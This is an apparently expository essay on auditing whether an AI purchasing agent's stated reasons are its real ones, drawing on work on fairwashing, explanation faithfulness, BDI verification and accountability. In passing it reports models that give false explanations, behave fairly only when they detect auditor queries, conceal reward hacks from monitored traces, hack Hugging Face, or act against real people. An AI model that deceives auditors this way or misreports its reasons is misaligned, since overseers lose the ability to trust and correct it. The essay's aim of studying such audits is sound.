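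Access to the model's internals is another way to separate the agents. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow a planted rule, such as answering yes if oversight is low and risk is above 70. Some models learned to state the rule, others to state a false one based on entirely different fields, and others to give no explanation. *Pando* also proves a limit on how much internal access can improve an auditor's predictions of a model's answers when the auditor already has the model's past answers and explanation. If the explanation describes the rule well enough, internal access adds nothing. Internal access is therefore most useful when the explanation is false or missing, but an auditor usually doesn't know in advance whether that is the case. Even with internal access, several circuits may fit the same evidence.

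Two agents can behave identically on every possible input but reach their decisions differently. For example, one might compare prices while the other reads a "lowest bid" label that is always accurate. The manager has little practical reason to care which agent placed the order, because the other would have placed the same one.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Researchers have studied the same problem in simpler models, such as those banks use to decide on loans. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where everyone wants the explanation to be informative, such as debugging, from those where interests conflict. For example, a bank that must explain a rejection wants an explanation that is hard to contest.

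A bank that refuses a loan has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if …" for each person in a standard set of German credit records with 20 features per applicant. All of them can be true at once. If a higher income and a different age would each have changed the decision, the bank can mention only income without saying anything false.

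The bank can also choose the explanation method, and four standard methods produced markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. It can choose the model too. On a set of diabetes records, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations differed even for a patient for whom their predictions matched. A cryptographic proof like ExpProof's would show that the bank followed its chosen method, but not that it chose the method impartially.

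Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations. For claim 6, reruns are better evidence than the note. But unlike a list of important features, an agent's note contains facts the manager can check and helps the engineer choose which reruns to try.

A company can also mislead an auditor by presenting a simpler, fairer model as a description of the one it uses. *Fairwashing* (2019) defines this practice and shows how to search automatically for such a substitute, either for a whole model or for a single decision.

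A substitute can closely match the real model and still hide a large gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a bank's real model approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group (60%) and 250 of 500 from another (50%). A substitute that approves 50 more people from the second group, but otherwise makes the same decisions, agrees with the real model on 95% of applicants. It approves 60% of each group, so it hides the gap of ten percentage points. In general, if the groups are the same size, a substitute that disagrees with the real model on a share *d* of applicants can hide a gap of up to 2*d*.

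Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such substitutes can also rationalize later decisions that weren't used to build them, and can work for other models. So an auditor can't expect to expose a substitute just by trying it on new cases. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all substitutes that closely match the real model. If the range is wide, a close match is poor evidence that the real model is fair.

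The purchasing agent's stated reason works like a substitute model of its decision process. The rule "choose the lowest eligible bid" might correctly predict 95 of the agent's next 100 orders, while the other five all go to the supplier with the best brochure.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this weakness affects every explanation method that has access only to a model's inputs and outputs. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in all relevant respects get the same kinds of explanation, whatever group they belong to. In their proof, they take an unfair model and build a version that treats real applicants as the original does, but behaves like a fair model on the inputs an auditor sends. The explanation method receives only the answers to its own queries, so it produces the same explanations it would for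 the fair model. They write that an audit of this kind is "never a certificate".

This proof requires the model to recognize the auditor's queries. Many explanation methods make that easy because they query the model about invented people who don't resemble real applicants. An auditor could avoid this by secretly submitting realistic applications, but would learn only how the model treats applications like those. Popoola and Sheppard also point to causal assumptions and models that are interpretable by design as ways around the limit.

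### Claims that nothing else mattered

In claim 7, the agent denies only one influence, the brochure. The manager would probably prefer a stronger assurance, such as "nothing else influenced me", but that covers every possible influence, and an engineer can test only those that someone has named.

Even when an engineer tests for a specific influence, the results can only bound how often it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the engineer draws 300 past orders at random, runs the agent on each with and without the supplier's brochure, and finds that the choice never changes. If brochures changed the choice in a share *p* of orders, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the share is about 1%. For a company that places 10,000 orders a year, up to about 100 could still depend on a brochure.

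The bound applies only to orders like those in the sample. If suppliers start writing brochures to persuade AI agents, the engineer has to test again.

The number of comparisons rises quickly as more influences are added. To be 95% confident that none of 20 named influences changes more than 1% of orders, the engineer can test each one at 99.75% confidence. This takes about 600 comparisons per influence, or 12,000 in all. Any influence that nobody thought of would remain untested, as would most combinations of the 20.

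The company can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program copy the prices, certificate dates and delivery dates from the suppliers' forms into a table, and showing the agent only that table. The brochure then can't influence the choice, and nobody has to list everything else the table leaves out. The model may still have learned in training to favor B's name, so the program should replace the names with letters. But an agent that sees only the table also can't react to news that B is close to bankruptcy.

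### How much a pass should change the manager's mind

A check can be useful evidence without settling the question. Suppose the manager is 80% confident that the agent's account is faithful, and that faithful accounts pass a certain check 95% of the time. The value of a pass depends on *u*, the share of unfaithful accounts that also pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an account is faithful after it passes is

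0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *u*).

| Unfaithful accounts that pass (*u*) | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 30% | 93% | 22% |

Redoing the arithmetic in claim 2 belongs in the top row, because an agent swayed by the brochure can subtract just as well as one that cares about price. Several such checks may make the note look thoroughly tested, even though the manager learns nothing from them about how the agent chose.

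Passing two checks from the bottom row would raise the manager's confidence to 98% if their results were independent. If the same accounts pass both, confidence stays at 93% after the second check.

The manager rarely knows *u*. Researchers can estimate it with planted hints, but real influences may be harder to catch.

Whether an explanation passes can also depend on how the checker defines faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that existing criteria can disagree about the same explanation. It traces the disagreements to differences over what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. For example, an agent that follows price in nine out of ten tests might pass a criterion based on the average but fail one that allows no exceptions.

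This lets a company that sells agents choose which criterion to report. Suppose it has five independent criteria, each of which 30% of unfaithful accounts pass. The probability that an unfaithful account passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the seller reports only a criterion that the account passed, the manager's confidence should rise from 80% to just 83%, instead of 93%. Buyers can prevent this by requiring the seller to name the criterion before running the test.

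### Why training on a check weakens it

A developer who rewards a model for passing a check rewards faithful and unfaithful accounts equally, as long as they pass. The model may become more faithful, or it may learn to write unfaithful accounts that pass. If training raises *u*, the share of unfaithful accounts that pass, from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else, a pass justifies 81% confidence that the account is faithful, down from 93%.

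Using a check to choose among finished models has a milder version of this effect. Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 80 give faithful accounts, and keeps only those that pass. About 76 faithful and six unfaithful models remain. The share of faithful models is higher than before, but repeating the same check will not find the six unfaithful ones, because they have already passed it.

Konrad and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval made wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to the people judging them. In Google's experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, a larger share of reward hacks went unmentioned in the traces when the training process had access to those traces.

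Training doesn't always make accounts harder to check. Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces for carrying information about the output, and a monitor not used in the training then caught more bad behavior. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one check out of training and model selection and using it only for the final assessment.

### Agents whose reasons are part of the program

The manager could read some agents' reasons directly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. A BDI purchasing agent might have the rule "if a supplier is the lowest bidder, has a valid certificate and can deliver on time, order from that supplier". When it orders from B, its reasons are the stored beliefs that triggered the rule.

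*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it straightforward to determine whether a BDI agent acted with a given intention. If nobody has modeled an agent's beliefs and reasoning, an investigator can claim only that its behavior shows evidence of an intention. The paper proposes ways to quantify that evidence.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, show how to verify the decisions of agents with explicit beliefs, using satellites and adaptive cruise control among their examples. Their method is model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution:

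1. Work out what information could reach the agent from outside.
2. Run the agent's decision-making on every possible combination of that information, if possible using its actual code.
3. Confirm that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

For the valve order, three yes-or-no facts about each of two suppliers give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Some are impossible, such as both suppliers being the lowest bidder, but including them does no harm. The checker could test all 64 and confirm that the agent never orders from a supplier it believes has no valid certificate. This covers every input, so there is no untested case in which the agent might behave differently. If the program never reads the brochure, claim 7 follows from how the program is built.

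The work of Dennis and colleagues is the strongest counterexample to the idea that an agent's reasons can't be certified. They say their guarantees concern the agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions. If someone has recorded an expired certificate as valid, the agent will order from the wrong supplier for exactly the reason it gives. Checking every combination of inputs also becomes slow as the number of possible inputs grows.

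The method doesn't transfer to a language model because the model's trace may contain the sentence "B's certificate is valid" without the next step depending on it. But a company could have a language model read the documents and a small BDI program choose the supplier, and a checker could then verify the choice. The brochure might still influence what the language model reports as fact, for example by leading it to record that B can deliver on time. The manager would at least have a short list of reported facts to compare with their sources.

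### Justified actions and real motives

The manager may not need to know the agent's motive. If B is the lowest eligible bidder, ordering from B was right under the purchasing rules, even if the brochure prompted the choice.

Konrad and colleagues defend a similar position for AI in general. Societies authorize surgeons to operate through exams, supervised practice and monitoring of results, and can withdraw that authority. They don't ask for a theory of how each surgeon thinks. Konrad and colleagues would authorize a particular use of AI if it is limited to a suitable domain, independently checkable, monitored, accountable, contestable and revocable. Failing any one condition would block the use, however well it met the others.

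They also warn that understanding a model's internals may not be enough to make it behave well. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and the model's output behavior.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) describes a related argument from medicine that if doctors reject an accurate system because nobody can explain it, and use a less accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people usually act on its output. In one experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

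Buijsman cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced such overreliance. This supports giving people explanations, but not necessarily ones that state the agent's real reasons. A sound comparison of the two bids would help the manager check the order even if the agent had chosen by following the brochure and written the comparison afterwards.

The case for real reasons is stronger when someone wants to contest a decision. Buijsman points out that a person can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning, but must first know what led to the decision. Suppose A shows that its price is lower than B's once freight is included. An agent that chose on price should change its mind, but one that followed the brochure might find another justification. Konrad and colleagues also want affected people to be able to obtain reasons and appeal, so their approach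 still faces the question of whether those reasons must be the real ones.

Motives also matter when the same agent will act again, because the brochure agent will order from B even when B is more expensive. The company would catch this by checking each order, but only for as long as it kept checking.

Investigators have another reason to want the real motive after an agent causes harm. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents would become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *Suspicious Minds* (O’Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. It opens with incidents from 2026, including the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic agent's false tip to a police department.

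The law often treats the same act differently depending on whether the person intended it, was careless or made an honest mistake. The cause of an AI agent's act also matters because it determines the remedy. The record of Claude Mythos 5's actions against real people in AISI's tests is the same whether it acted because it mistook them for simulated ones or would have acted anyway. If it was mistaken, making it clearer which people are real might prevent a repeat. If it would have acted anyway, that would not help, and the developer would have to change the model.

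Buijsman proposes making decisions explainable without explainable AI by having people make the important ones themselves, for reasons they can give without referring to the AI's output, instead of approving what it recommends. The manager could use the agent to collect quotes and certificates, then compare the bids and choose a supplier. The company would have a reason for the order that did not depend on the agent's motive, although the agent would still influence which facts the manager saw. This is practical for an order worth $41,000, but not for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day.
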